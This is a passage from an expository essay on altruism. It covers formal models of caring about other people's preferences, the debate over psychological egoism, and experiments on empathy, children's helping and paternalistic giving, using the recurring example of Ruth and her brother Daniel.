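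It isn't clear whether Daniel's wants should get this extra weight. His success is what Ruth's mother wants most, and if Ruth cares whether her mother gets what she wants, it would be strange to ignore that. But suppose Ruth has an uncle whom she loves as much as she loves Daniel, and whom nobody else loves. His wants would get a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for Daniel's, and it seems unfair that they should count for less because he is lonely. Solving the equations doesn't settle this, because it shows that Ruth has a definite total but not that she would endorse the weights in it.

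A better answer is to give each person a fixed amount of weight to divide. Suppose the mother keeps half of hers for her own wants and gives half to Daniel, who keeps all of his. Ruth keeps half of hers and gives a quarter to each of them. In Ruth's total, her own wants then get 0.5, Daniel's 0.375 and her mother's 0.125. Daniel's wants still get more weight than his mother's, but only because she passes on to him half of the weight Ruth gives her. This is close to Sobel's autonomy principle, and it keeps the equations well behaved as long as everyone keeps some weight for their own wants.

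Affection can distort a vote as well. In *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, two parents consider splitting the cost of an expensive toy. The child would gain 10 and each parent would lose 9. Each parent cares as much about the child as about themselves, but not at all about the other parent, so each sees a net gain of 1. The child is selfish and wants the toy. All three are in favour, even though the total is a loss of 8, because each parent counts all of the child's gain but only half of the cost.

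Mutual affection doesn't always prevent this. In a variant from the same essay, the parents lose 5 each and the child gains 9, and the child and each parent give one another a weight of 0.8. Each parent comes out 2.2 ahead and the child 1 ahead, but their personal gains and losses add up to −1. The essay's formula has no echoes, since each person cares only about the others' personal gains and losses. So restricting concern to others' own wants doesn't stop double counting when somebody adds up everyone's verdicts. To avoid it, that person would have to count only the personal gains and losses, and leaving out some of people's preferences needs its own justification.

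### A condition for any number of people

In a larger group, it isn't enough for ab to be below 1 for every pair. Suppose there are three people, and each gives each of the others a weight of 0.6. Then ab is 0.36 for every pair, but if an outcome is worth 1 to each person in terms of their own wants, each person's total has to equal 1 plus 1.2 times itself, which makes it −5.

Bergstrom (1999) gives the general theory in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*. It uses a square matrix with a row and a column for each person. The diagonal entries are 1, and every other entry is minus the weight that the person in the row gives to the person in the column. The system is well behaved when this matrix has a *dominant diagonal*. In the simplest case, this means that the weights each person gives to others add up to less than 1. The weights can also be larger, provided that changing the units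 of each person's satisfaction can bring every person's total below 1. For two people, this is possible exactly when the product of their weights, ab, is below 1. Ruth's weight of 3 and Daniel's of 0.2 meet this condition because their product is 0.6.

Simon and colleagues state Bergstrom's condition as the Hawkins–Simon condition, which economists use in models of industries that buy one another's products. The determinant of the matrix must be positive, and so must the determinant of every smaller matrix formed by leaving some people out. In either form, the condition ensures that the effects of people's concern for one another shrink toward zero as they pass back and forth.

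Even small weights can violate the condition. In a village of eleven people who each give every other villager a weight of 0.1, the weights add up to exactly 1 for each villager, and the equations fail as they do in Pearce's example. However small the weight, if everybody gives it to everybody else's *total* satisfaction, the equations will fail in a large enough population. An agent who wants to care equally about everyone therefore has to give weight only to other people's own wants, or divide a fixed amount of weight among them. Bergstrom also extends the theory to an endless series of generations that care about one another.

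Ray and Vohra assume a well-behaved system and ask how people in it would act. In their "game of love and hate", each player's payoff depends on their own action and on the other players' payoffs, but never directly on what the others do. Every combination of actions must determine unique, finite payoffs, even when some players' payoffs are held fixed, and each payoff must vary continuously with the others. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own action. Ray and Vohra prove that every equilibrium of such a game is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no alternative would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

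The theorem covers players who hate each other as well as those who love each other. Equilibria are often wasteful in other games. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. Ray and Vohra show that one can rewrite the dilemma so that the players affect each other only through payoffs, but the rewritten version always breaks one of their other conditions.

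Ray and Vohra's result has limited bearing on helping, because it covers only games in which each player's actions affect the others solely through that player's own payoff. When Ruth paints the dining room, she brings Daniel's restaurant closer to opening whether or not she enjoys the work. Her action affects him directly, so the theorem doesn't apply to their case. Ray and Vohra don't claim that games of love and hate are common.

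### Agents as functions

All these formulas multiply weights by scores, and the scores depend on a choice of scale. If we had scored the loan at 3 for Daniel instead of 6, he would still have preferred it to nothing, but Ruth would have taken the long trip. *On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) gives a minimal example. An agent scores option B one point higher than option A, and adds the other person's score to its own. The other person prefers A. The agent chooses B if we score A half a point higher than B for the other person, but chooses A if we score it two points higher, even though both scorings describe the same preference for A over B.

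So giving Daniel's satisfaction a weight of 0.5 in Ruth's preferences means nothing until somebody fixes a scale for comparing his satisfaction with hers. Simon and colleagues accept this, and point out that the comparison takes place only within one person's preferences. Ruth has to decide how much of her trip to give up for Daniel's plans, but nobody has to find a scale that suits everyone. Simon and colleagues also assume that Ruth and Daniel agree about which improvements for him are equally large. If filling ten more tables matters as much to Daniel as getting a better oven, Ruth must count the two as equal improvements for him.

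Rankings are one way to get numbers from bare preferences. Under the Borda rule from voting theory, an option scores points for its place in Ruth's ranking and its place in Daniel's, and Ruth picks the option with the highest total. But this makes her choice between two options depend on a third. Suppose Ruth's own preference is for Daniel to run a catering van, and Daniel prefers a restaurant. With only those two options, the scores tie. If his office job is added as a third option, and Ruth ranks it last while Daniel ranks it second, the restaurant wins by 5 points to 4. If Ruth ranks it second and Daniel ranks it last, the van wins by the same score.

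Dziewulski and Woźny define altruism without numbers. They treat an agent as a function whose input is another person's preferences and whose output is the agent's own preferences. A description of Ruth would list what she would prefer if Daniel wanted a restaurant, what she would prefer if he wanted to sail round the world, and so on for every set of preferences he might have.

This framework mostly concerns agents with stable *core preferences*, the preferences they would act on in isolation. When the other person is indifferent between two options, such an agent always ranks them the same way, and that ranking reveals its core preferences. Core preferences are the framework's counterpart of own wants.

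The *conformist* always wants what the other person wants. If Daniel wants to sail, so does the conformist. The *paternalist* has fixed preferences, whatever the other person wants. Dziewulski and Woźny also call this agent egocentric, because in their framework it makes no difference whether the fixed preferences are for the agent's own pleasure or for what the agent thinks is good for the other person. Someone who makes Daniel keep his office job for the sake of his health, whatever he wants, is a paternalist on this definition. The *contrarian* always wants the opposite of what the other person wants.

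One agent is more altruistic than a second, on their account, if the other person would always like the first agent's choices at least as much as the second's, whatever that person's preferences and the available options. (The full definition also allows for ties.) The conformist is more altruistic than any other agent. But no paternalist is more altruistic than another, provided people's preferences can vary widely enough, because some people would prefer the choices of a paternalist who insists on health and others would prefer those of one who insists on adventure.

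An agent is altruistic in absolute terms if it is more altruistic than a paternalist with the same core preferences. Dziewulski and Woźny prove that an agent is altruistic in this sense if and only if it obeys a form of the Pareto principle, which requires it to follow its core preferences whenever they agree with the other person's preferences.

This principle is very easy to satisfy. Dziewulski and Woźny count every agent as at least as altruistic as itself, so even the paternalist satisfies it. Ruth could ignore Daniel and still satisfy it, because whenever they agreed she would do what they both wanted. The comparison between agents is more informative, because it requires the more altruistic agent's choices to suit the other person at least as well in every case.

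The framework also can't distinguish ends from means. If Ruth went along with Daniel's wishes only to stop him complaining at dinner, the same function might describe her. The function specifies what she would prefer in response to each of his preferences, but not why, so we still need something like the test of holding the effects fixed.

Dziewulski and Woźny avoid the circularity by letting the other person's preferences influence the agent's but not the reverse, and they leave the two-way case for later work. If both people were conformists, any set of preferences would fit as long as they shared it, which is the same problem Rawls's voters have. If one were a conformist and the other a contrarian, both would have to be indifferent between all the options. Whether or not preferences are given numbers, somebody needs preferences that don't come from anyone else.

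### Another's goal as a limit

So far Ruth has weighed Daniel's wants against her own. She could instead treat them as a limit, pursuing her own wants but ruling out any option worth less than 5 to Daniel. Between the long trip (10 for her, 0 for him) and the shorter trip with the loan (8 and 6), she again takes the shorter one. Suppose she could also give up most of her trip and lend him nearly everything, which is worth 3 to her and 20 to him. If she gave his wants half as much weight as her own, she would choose this, since 3 + 10 is more than 8 + 3. With the limit, she keeps her shorter trip, because once Daniel has 5, more for him makes no difference to her. The limit would also make her refuse an option worth 1,000 to her and 4 to him, which she would accept if she were weighing his wants against hers.

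The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew a related distinction between *sympathy* and *commitment* in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. If hearing about the torture of others makes you sick, you feel sympathy, in which your own welfare depends on theirs. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. A committed person may knowingly choose an option that leaves them worse off than another available option.

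Commitment in that sense is compatible with weights, because U1 measures how far Ruth gets what she wants, and she can give Daniel's wants a weight without feeling any better for it. Sen later went further and held that a committed person may act without pursuing their own goals. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he describes an airline passenger who has been enjoying the sun but lowers the window shade so that his neighbour can play a computer game. The passenger thinks the game is a waste of time and doesn't want to promote it, but he lets the neighbour pursue his own goal.

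In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), Philip Pettit accepts that other people's goals can change one's own, but denies that they can replace them. To act intentionally is to act on some goal in light of one's beliefs. If the passenger lowers the shade on purpose, he must be trying to achieve something, such as letting his neighbour see the screen. That is now one of his goals, even if he has it only because of what his neighbour wants.

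We can always rewrite a limit mathematically as part of what the agent is trying to maximise. If we subtract a million points from Ruth's total whenever Daniel gets less than 5, she will make the choices described above. This seems to support Pettit, but only weakly, because we could do the same with the rules of chess. A chess player is trying to win, and she doesn't weigh winning against a second aim of moving her bishops diagonally. The rules limit how she pursues her aim, and calling them a further goal hides the difference between a limit and a goal.

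Some of the disagreement is about the word "goal". Pettit is right if it covers anything that leads a person to act on purpose, but if it covers only what a person sets out to bring about, Sen's passenger can make room for his neighbour's goal without adopting it. If Ruth respected Daniel's plans only as a limit, without adopting them, she would keep out of his way and perhaps lend him enough to get started, but she would hardly spend her weekends painting his dining room. Even then, she would care about not standing in the way of what he wants, and she might care about that for its own sake or only to keep the peace.

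## Whether concern for others always serves the self: arguments and experiments

If Ruth stays out of Daniel's way only to keep the peace, she is looking after herself. Psychological egoists think something similar is always true of everyone. They don't deny that people help one another, or that Ruth wants Daniel to have his restaurant. But they hold that all of a person's terminal desires are for his or her own good, so whatever Ruth wants for Daniel, she wants as a means to her own good.

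The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln was defending psychological egoism when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. His companion pointed out that he had refuted himself. Lincoln replied that he had done it for his own peace of mind, because he would have had none all day if he had left the old sow worrying about her piglets.

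The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* distinguishes this strong view from two weaker ones. The first is that a desire for our own good is always among our motives, though there may be others. The second is that we never knowingly make ourselves worse off, though we may help people for their own sake when doing so does us no harm. Ruth could fit either description and still want Daniel's success as an end. Only the strong view rules this out, and a single terminal desire for something other than one's own good would refute it.

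A desire that refutes egoism need not be kind. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to take place in the cathedral. If he provides for it in his will, he can't be hoping to enjoy it. If anybody has a desire like that, egoism is false, but altruism doesn't follow, because philosophers usually define altruism as a terminal desire for another person's *well-being*. If Ruth wants as an end that Daniel get what he wants, whether or not it does him any good, she is a counterexample to egoism without being an altruist in the usual sense.

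### Satisfying one's own desires

The quickest argument for egoism is that whenever Ruth does something on purpose, she is trying to satisfy a desire of her own, so she must always be seeking her own satisfaction.

Joseph Butler anticipated this argument in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He wrote that if we call every desire self-love because it belongs to the person who has it, then no creature can act from anything but self-love. Using the word this way leaves open what people want, since a desire that belongs to Ruth can still be about Daniel.

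In *Psychological Egoism*, an essay dating from 1958, Joel Feinberg finds a second confusion, over the word "satisfaction". Ruth wants her desires satisfied in the trivial sense that she wants the things she desires to come about, but the egoist has to claim that she is always after a feeling of contentment.

An older version of the argument, which draws on Plato, treats all desire as a kind of hunger. A hungry man wants the feeling of having eaten, not the act of swallowing food, and if he still felt hungry after a meal, he would not have got what he wanted. But many desires are not like this. A father may save money so that his young children will be prosperous long after his death. He can't expect to feel anything when they prosper, and he may doubt the plan too much to take much comfort in it now.

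Feinberg also complains that egoists never say what they would count as unselfish behaviour, and he suspects that they would count nothing. The charge fits some egoists, but the theory itself can be falsified. Egoism is false if anyone has a terminal desire for something other than their own good, however hard such a desire may be to detect.

### The pleasure of helping

Lincoln's reply to his companion points to a better argument. Helping often brings pleasure or relief, and refusing to help often brings guilt. Perhaps people help in order to get the good feelings and avoid the bad ones.

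Butler answers that pleasure of this kind depends on wanting something else first. We enjoy eating food more than we would enjoy swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. Feinberg applies the point to Lincoln. If Lincoln had not cared at all about the sow and her piglets, it would be hard to explain why leaving them to drown would have disturbed his peace of mind. Likewise, Ruth will be delighted on opening night because she wants Daniel to have his restaurant, while a passer-by who doesn't care about Daniel will not.

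*Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations* (Brunero, 2002) attributes a similar point about guilt to Thomas Nagel. People feel guilty about failing to help only if they already think they had a reason to help, so the wish to avoid guilt can't be their basic reason for helping.

These replies show that an egoist can't prove the theory by pointing to the pleasure that follows kind acts, but they don't show that the theory is false. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson explain why in *Unto Others* (1998). We can infer from Butler's argument that a desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating it, but a more basic desire for pleasure might come before the desire for food. An egoist can therefore accept that Ruth's delight depends on her wanting Daniel to succeed, and add that she wants this only because of what his success does for her.

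### Desires that rewards keep going

The egoist could say that rewards sustain Ruth's desire. In 1964 the philosopher Michael Slote argued that the psychology of the day gave this idea some support. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner thought that people are born with a few self-regarding drives, such as hunger and thirst, and acquire all their other motives through rewards that serve those drives. On this theory, an acquired motive disappears if the rewards stop completely, so kind motives depend on selfish ones to last as well as to form.

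Psychologists have since abandoned behaviourism as a general theory of learning. But suppose it were right about Ruth, and her concern would fade if nobody thanked her and Daniel's successes stopped pleasing her. It still wouldn't follow that she helps him for the thanks or the pleasure. The nineteenth-century psychologist William James compared causes of this kind to the coal on a steamship. The ship burns coal all the way across the ocean, but nobody makes the voyage in order to burn coal.

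Brunero distinguishes two ways a desire can involve a means. Alice wants her father to be healthy because his health will make her mother happy. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and *wanting* this gives Barry a warm feeling. Alice wants her father's health as a means, and her belief about its effect on her mother guides what she does. Barry's father's health isn't a means to the warm feeling, because the feeling comes from Barry's desire, and Barry doesn't need any belief about how the feeling arises.

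Sober and Wilson imagine a heroin addict who can get the drug only by helping people. He is not an altruist, and they think the same is true of someone hooked on the pleasure of helping. Brunero answers that the addict helps because he believes helping will get him heroin. Most people who feel good about helping have no comparable plan, so the pleasure may explain why they keep wanting to help without being their goal.

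An egoist might reply that Barry does have a plan, because he wants his kind wishes to bring him good feelings. Brunero objects that this reply makes Barry's motive self-directed by definition, since a desire about one's own desires is always about oneself. This objection seems too hasty, because whether Barry is seeking those feelings is a factual question about him. But an egoist who says he is needs evidence, and few people seem to cultivate kind wishes in order to feel good.

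Ruth could also pass the fixed-effects test today and still stop caring after ten years without reward, because the test concerns what she wants now for a future without the rewards, not what she would want after living through it.

Rewards may not even work through pleasure. In 1990 Carolyn Morillo defended a form of egoism, citing evidence, mostly from rats, that the brain's reward centre is also its pleasure centre. Kent Berridge and other neuroscientists then found that how much a rat wants something can differ from how much it likes it. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder concluded that the reward centre can activate the pleasure centre but is distinct from it.

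### Elaine and the electric shocks

None of these arguments refutes egoism, but together they remove most of the reasons for believing it. Hume thought this was enough. He described a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and dies of grief when the child dies, and said that egoists must explain what she stood to gain. Sober and Wilson answer that common sense deserves no special trust on a factual question about motives. Introspection doesn't help much either, because people are often wrong about why they do things.

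The psychologist C. Daniel Batson looked for situations in which a selfish helper and an unselfish one would behave differently. He began from the finding that people help more when they feel *empathy*, meaning warm, compassionate feelings for someone in need. He distinguishes empathy from *personal distress*, which is feeling alarmed or upset oneself. His *empathy-altruism hypothesis* says that empathy produces a terminal desire for the other person's good. But an egoist could also explain the finding by saying that empathy is unpleasant and people help to make it stop.

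In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) tested the explanation that people help in order to stop their own distress at seeing someone suffer. They gave some participants another way to stop it. Forty-four female students each watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked at a task. Elaine was an accomplice, and the broadcast was a recording. After the second trial, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the assistant suggested that the participant might take her place.

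The experimenters told some of the women that if they refused, they could leave at once, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. They also gave each woman a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Elaine's values and interests closely matched those of half the women, which tends to raise empathy, and were very different from those of the rest.

A woman who only wants to end her own discomfort should leave when leaving is easy, however much empathy she feels. But if she wants Elaine to stop suffering, leaving won't get her what she wants. The hypotheses therefore make different predictions for only one of the four groups, the women who felt a lot of empathy and could easily leave.

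| Empathy | Leaving | Predicted helping if empathy only causes discomfort | Predicted helping if empathy causes altruism | Took Elaine's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | Low | Low | 18% |
| Low | Hard | High | High | 64% |
| High | Easy | Low | High | 91% |
| High | Hard | High | High | 82% |

The result matched Batson's prediction. But each group had only eleven women, so 91% is ten people and 18% is two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* counts six experiments that Batson's team ran to test this explanation. The experiments used different people in need and different ways of making it easy to leave, and nearly all showed the same pattern.

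The exception was a version in which the experimenters told people that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people who felt a good deal of empathy then tended to leave when they could. Batson had expected this, because a terminal desire can be weaker than the desire to avoid severe pain. His reply is fair, since Ruth can care about Daniel's wants for their own sake and give them only a small weight. But a hypothesis that allows for both helping and leaving is harder to refute, so the case for it depends on the experiments in which helping was easy enough for a weak concern to show.

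### Memory, other people and God

Leaving the room doesn't always end the discomfort. Someone who walked out on her distressed mother would expect to keep thinking about her all day. If empathy makes people expect such thoughts about Elaine, they might help her just to avoid having them, even when they are free to leave. In 2009 Stocks and colleagues tested this possibility by varying how easily people expected to stop thinking about the person in need. Empathy still went with helping when people expected this to be fairly easy.

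People might also help because they fear what others will think of them. In an experiment by Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986), students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student hoping to find a friend, and then received an invitation to spend time with her. The experimenters asked some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to read the notes objectively. They also led some to believe that nobody, including Janet, would know if they refused. The students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than those who had read objectively, even when they believed a refusal would be secret.

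The encyclopedia entry also raises the possibility that people think God will know whether they helped. If they believe that God punishes those who don't help, and punishes them more when they have felt empathy, sealed envelopes make no difference. Batson's team did not test this, and a strict egoist can still defend it. But being compatible with the data is only weak support for a hypothesis. This one requires that people feel watched by God mainly when they feel tender towards somebody, and it would be more persuasive with independent evidence that they do.

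### Sadness and what would relieve it

The psychologist Robert Cialdini, with Schaller and colleagues, proposed a more serious rival explanation in *Empathy-Based Helping* (1987): empathy makes people sad, and they help to cheer themselves up. This explains why being free to leave makes so little difference, since a sad person who goes home is still sad. In their first experiment, people who felt empathy no longer helped more than others if they had received an unexpected payment or praise beforehand. In the second, the experimenters gave people a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. Those people didn't show the usual increase in helping, even though they felt a lot of empathy.

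Batson's team responded with a 1989 experiment, described in May's *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (2011). The experimenters told some participants that they would soon see a short film of a kind that reliably causes "strong feelings of happiness and pleasure". They asked each person to name a film or programme of that kind, then assured them that they would be watching something similar. Anyone who only wanted cheering up could refuse to help and wait for the film, but people who felt a lot of empathy still tended to help.

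Sober and Wilson thought that this result refuted only a crude form of egoism. Sadness is usually about something, so perhaps those who felt empathy wanted relief from their sadness about this particular person, and knew that a cheerful film would not provide it.

Joshua May replies that this explanation is not egoistic once we spell it out. In one of the two versions he considers, people want only to feel better but believe that nothing except helping will achieve this. May finds the belief implausible, because everybody knows that there are many ways to improve one's mood. If a joke made people choose comedies when offered a television, he says, we would conclude that it had made them want to watch a comedy, not that they wanted entertainment of any sort and had come to believe that only comedies could provide it.

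In the other version, people want something more specific, which is relief from their sadness about this person *through an improvement in that person's situation*. This explains why the film was no substitute. But then the other person's benefit is part of what they want, not merely a way to get it. May calls someone whose benefit a desire requires in this way an *essential beneficiary*. On his account, a desire is egoistic only if the person who has it is its sole essential beneficiary.

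His examples show that desires mentioning two people can differ in whose benefit they require. Milhouse wants to steal an enjoyable kiss from Lisa and doesn't care how she feels about it, so his desire requires a benefit only for himself. Nate wants to be the one who rescues Brenda from under an overturned car, which requires a benefit for her. Liz wants a game of tennis that she and Tracy will both enjoy. Although this requires a benefit for Liz too, nobody would have such a desire if egoism were true.

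May's argument is weakest in its treatment of the first version. It isn't absurd to believe that a particular sadness will last as long as its cause. Ruth might think that only an open restaurant will lift her disappointment for Daniel. But if she only wanted to lose the disappointment, she should be equally happy to forget about him, and the experiment by Stocks and colleagues suggests that people who feel empathy are not trying to forget the person they feel it for. This supports May's conclusion better than the joke does.

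May defines his test in terms of benefit, but the same reasoning can apply to wants. If Ruth wants the relief that would come from Daniel getting his restaurant, and would not accept relief any other way, then his getting it is part of her end. May concedes that the experiments can't tell us whether people want the other person's good by itself or together with something for themselves, but either answer would refute egoism.

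### Oneness

A decade later, Cialdini took a different approach with Brown and other colleagues in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997). They accept that Batson's account had repeatedly done better than the egoistic alternatives, but argue that when we take other people's perspective or feel close to them, we come to see part of ourselves in them. If the boundary between self and other has blurred, helping the other may not be selfless.

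In their first study, 90 students each thought of someone of their own sex, either a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative. They imagined that this person had just been evicted and chose one of seven increasingly demanding kinds of help, from nothing or an apartment guide up to offers of a place to stay. They also rated their feelings of empathy, sadness and distress. To measure "oneness", the researchers asked the students how far they would use "we" for themselves and the other person, and had them pick one of seven pairs of overlapping circles to represent the relationship. In this study and two others, empathy no longer predicted help once the researchers took oneness into account.

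Cialdini and colleagues also tried to fix a weakness in Batson's strategy. He had ruled out one selfish motive at a time, each in its own experiment. But people might help out of guilt in one situation and to relieve sadness in another, so ruling out a motive in one situation is little evidence against it in another. Measuring several motives at once was a good response, though the students only said what they would do for someone in an imagined emergency.

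Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, had already doubted that people ever really merge with others, "except perhaps in some mystical states". In 1997 Batson and other colleagues criticised the methods of the oneness studies and ran two experiments that avoided the problems they had found, and empathy again clearly played a part in helping.

A more basic difficulty is that overlapping circles don't measure the kind of identity that egoism needs. A woman of thirty who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she will be the same person at seventy. Nobody who draws two overlapping circles thinks that she and her brother are one person in that sense. If she did, as May observed in another paper, she would be deluded. Cialdini and colleagues themselves say that the merging is conceptual and that nobody confuses the two bodies. But then it is hard to see what makes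 the help selfish, since Ruth still has to ask Daniel what he wants on the menu even if she says "we" about the restaurant.

The studies may still show something about what causes people to help. Perhaps closeness, rather than empathy, leads people to help their relatives. That would count against Batson's theory of where altruism comes from, but it would not mean that concern for a relative is really concern for oneself.

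### Replications and rivals that nobody has excluded

Most of these experiments were small, and psychologists have since failed to repeat many well-known findings from the same period. The link between empathy and helping, however, has held up. In *Digital Altruists* (2018), McAuliffe and colleagues registered their plans in advance, tested the link with 680 people online, and described their results as "unambiguously supportive". This replicates the starting point of Batson's programme but not his case against each selfish explanation.

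In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (2020), McAuliffe and other colleagues later reviewed the instructions that psychologists use to raise empathy. They found that asking people to imagine a victim's feelings makes little difference compared with giving no instructions, while asking them to stay objective lowers their empathy. So in experiments like the one with Janet, the unusual group may be the people asked to stay objective. If anything, this makes concern for others look more ordinary than Batson's label "high empathy" suggests.

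A different criticism is that Batson compared altruism only with egoism. People may help because they have a terminal desire to follow a moral principle or another norm their culture teaches. They may also help out of habit, with no terminal desire behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers have hardly begun to test altruism against these alternatives. But none of them would support egoism. Someone who helps only because she ought to is not acting for her own good.

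Mendonca (2023), in *Altruistic Motivation Beyond Ultimate Desires*, argues that the dispute is virtually impossible to settle as long as people define altruism by terminal desires. No experiment can observe such a desire directly, and an inventive egoist can always suggest another hidden motive, but the same is true of many claims about the mind. Egoists have made specific predictions about when people will stop helping, and these have mostly failed. Egoism is also meant to be true of everyone without exception, so such failures count against it much more than they would against the opposing view. The evidence makes egoism improbable, though it doesn't establish exactly what people care about instead.

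### Two-year-olds and the pleasure of getting the credit

Very young children have had less time to learn that they can benefit from being kind. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of eighteen months will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. Rewarding them seems to make them less keen to help.

In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello (2012) studied why young children help others. Thirty-six two-year-olds watched an adult who needed something that was out of reach. Some of the children were free to help. Parents held the others back, and for some of these children another adult helped, while for the rest nobody did. The researchers measured the children's pupils before and afterwards, because pupils widen when a person is aroused or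 concerned.

The children's pupils were wider when nobody helped the adult than when the child or another adult did, and it made no difference which of them helped. If the children had wanted credit, or the satisfaction of doing it themselves, watching somebody else hand over the object should have left them as aroused as before. They apparently wanted the adult to have the object, whoever brought it.

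This is good evidence against one selfish motive, but it doesn't exclude another. The children may have found it unpleasant to watch an adult struggle, in which case anybody's help would bring relief. The experimenters gave them no easy way to stop watching, so the study doesn't test for this motive as the Elaine experiment did. In a 2009 discussion on a National Humanities Center website, Batson wrote that much of children's helping is probably not based on empathy. It may therefore not be altruistic, or it may be altruism from some other source.

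Hepach and colleagues also tested whether children help just because they like to see things put back in their place. In *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (2016), they found that two-year-olds preferred to bring an adult the object he needed over one he didn't, although returning either would have tidied up equally well. Credit does seem to matter later. In a 2023 study by Hepach and others, two-year-olds stood about equally tall, a sign of positive emotion, after helping and after watching someone else help, while five-year-olds stood taller when they had helped themselves. A wish for credit can evidently be added to an earlier concern for others, so finding selfish motives in adults doesn't show that they have no other motives.

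### Requests, aims and feelings

Even if the experiments show that some people care about others as an end, they don't show whether those people care about what others want or about what is good for them. Elaine wants the shocks to stop, and it would be good for her if they did. Janet wants a friend and would be better off with one. Hepach and colleagues concluded that two-year-olds have a genuine concern for others' *welfare*, but an adult who reaches for an object has shown only that he wants it. To find out which one people care about, experimenters need cases where the two differ, such as the one in which Daniel's doctor warns him that the restaurant will wreck his health.

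Alia Martin and Kristina Olson (2013), in *When Kids Know Better*, put three-year-olds in a mild version of that position. An adult asked each child for a particular object that she needed for a task, such as a cup for pouring water. That object was broken, but a working one was nearby. The children often gave her the other one instead. They did this much less when the object she had asked for would serve her purpose.

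Martin and Olson call this paternalistic helping. The children did think they knew better than the adult, but they overruled her only about the means. She wanted the cup so that she could pour water, and the children gave her what she needed to do it. In the terms used for Ruth, they set aside an instrumental want in favour of the want behind it. A child who cared only about the adult's wants would do the same, so the study shows that three-year-olds can look past a request to its purpose, but not that they would overrule the purpose.

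People will also put somebody's aims ahead of how that person feels. In *Cruel to Be Kind*, 140 people played a video game in which a supposed fellow player had a goal of either confronting or avoiding something. Those who had taken the other player's perspective chose to make the player angrier when the goal was confrontation and more afraid when it was avoidance, although they gained nothing by it. Concern for the player's comfort should have led them to do the opposite. But they might have thought that success would be good for the player overall, so the experiment distinguishes concern for someone's aims from concern for their passing feelings, but not from concern for their welfare.

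### Patches for smokers and choices for strangers

Economists have come closer to separating wants from welfare, because they can use money. If donors care only about what a person wants, they should prefer giving her cash to giving her a product of the same price, since she can use the cash to buy the product or anything else she wants more.

In *Is Altruism Paternalistic?* (2007), Fredrik Jacobsson, Magnus Johannesson and Lars Borgquist let people give part of a sum to a patient with diabetes who smoked. Some could give money, and others could give nicotine patches, which help people stop smoking. Those who could give patches gave about 40 per cent more on average. In a second experiment, donors could divide their gift between money and patches, and more than 90 per cent of what they gave was in patches.

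Donors of this kind clearly care more about the patient's health than about letting him decide. They could still be serving one of his wants against another, because many smokers wish they could stop, and a smoker may want help with that while knowing that he would spend cash on cigarettes. But the donors hadn't asked him. They gave patches to someone who might have preferred groceries, and they gave more when he had no choice. Still, people who could give only money did give some, so they were willing to pay for whatever the patient chose to buy.

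In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels studied people who could restrict a stranger's options. Each "choice architect" decided which payments another participant could choose from, some smaller and sooner, others larger and later. They often removed the smaller, sooner payments, even when they could have given advice and left the decision to the other person. They believed this would benefit the other person.

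The choice architects' restrictions fitted their own ideals about how a person should choose, as though they wanted strangers to live up to the standards they aspired to themselves. Protecting people from temptation does not seem to have been their main aim. Economists often treat the pull of immediate money as a mistake, and a friend might help you avoid what you yourself consider a mistake. But choice architects also removed the earlier payments when every payment lay in the future, so that nobody would be tempted by immediate cash, and they did not mainly remove the options they themselves found hard to resist. Those who restricted others' choices in the laboratory were also more likely to support real paternalistic policies.

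The choice architects are closest to the paternalist in Dziewulski and Woźny's framework, whose preferences for another person stay the same whatever that person wants. They weren't being selfish, since they gained nothing from another person's patience. But if they substituted their own ideals for the other person's good without finding out anything about her, they didn't quite care for her welfare in Darwall's sense either. Someone who treated Daniel as the choice architects treated strangers might close the restaurant and call that looking after him.

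In both economic experiments, participants dealt with strangers and could only guess what they wanted. Both experiments also involved a familiar standard of good behaviour, such as giving up smoking or saving. Ruth, by contrast, has known Daniel all his life and has heard him explain why he wants the restaurant. People may defer more to someone whose reasons they understand. The experiments show that other concerns often outweigh concern for what others want, but an agent can still hold a terminal value when something else outweighs it.

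A direct test would have to combine these designs with Batson's. Instead of receiving shocks, Elaine would want somebody to finish copying out her late grandfather's weather records, though this would do nothing for her welfare and she would never learn whether anyone had done it. Participants would read her reasons, know that no one would thank them, and be free to leave. If those who had taken her point of view stayed to copy out the records, neither self-interest nor concern for her welfare would easily explain it. Experimenters would still have to rule out the possibility that participants stayed because they thought one ought to respect people's wishes, perhaps by testing whether the same participants would do as much for someone whose reasons they had never heard.

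## How a concern that begins as a means becomes an end

Suppose an experiment showed that Ruth cares about Daniel's plans for their own sake. A sceptic could still ask how she came to care. When she was nine, her parents let her stay up late if she had helped her little brother, so she helped him in order to stay up. The sceptic may say that if her present concern grew out of that arrangement, it is still ultimately self-interested.

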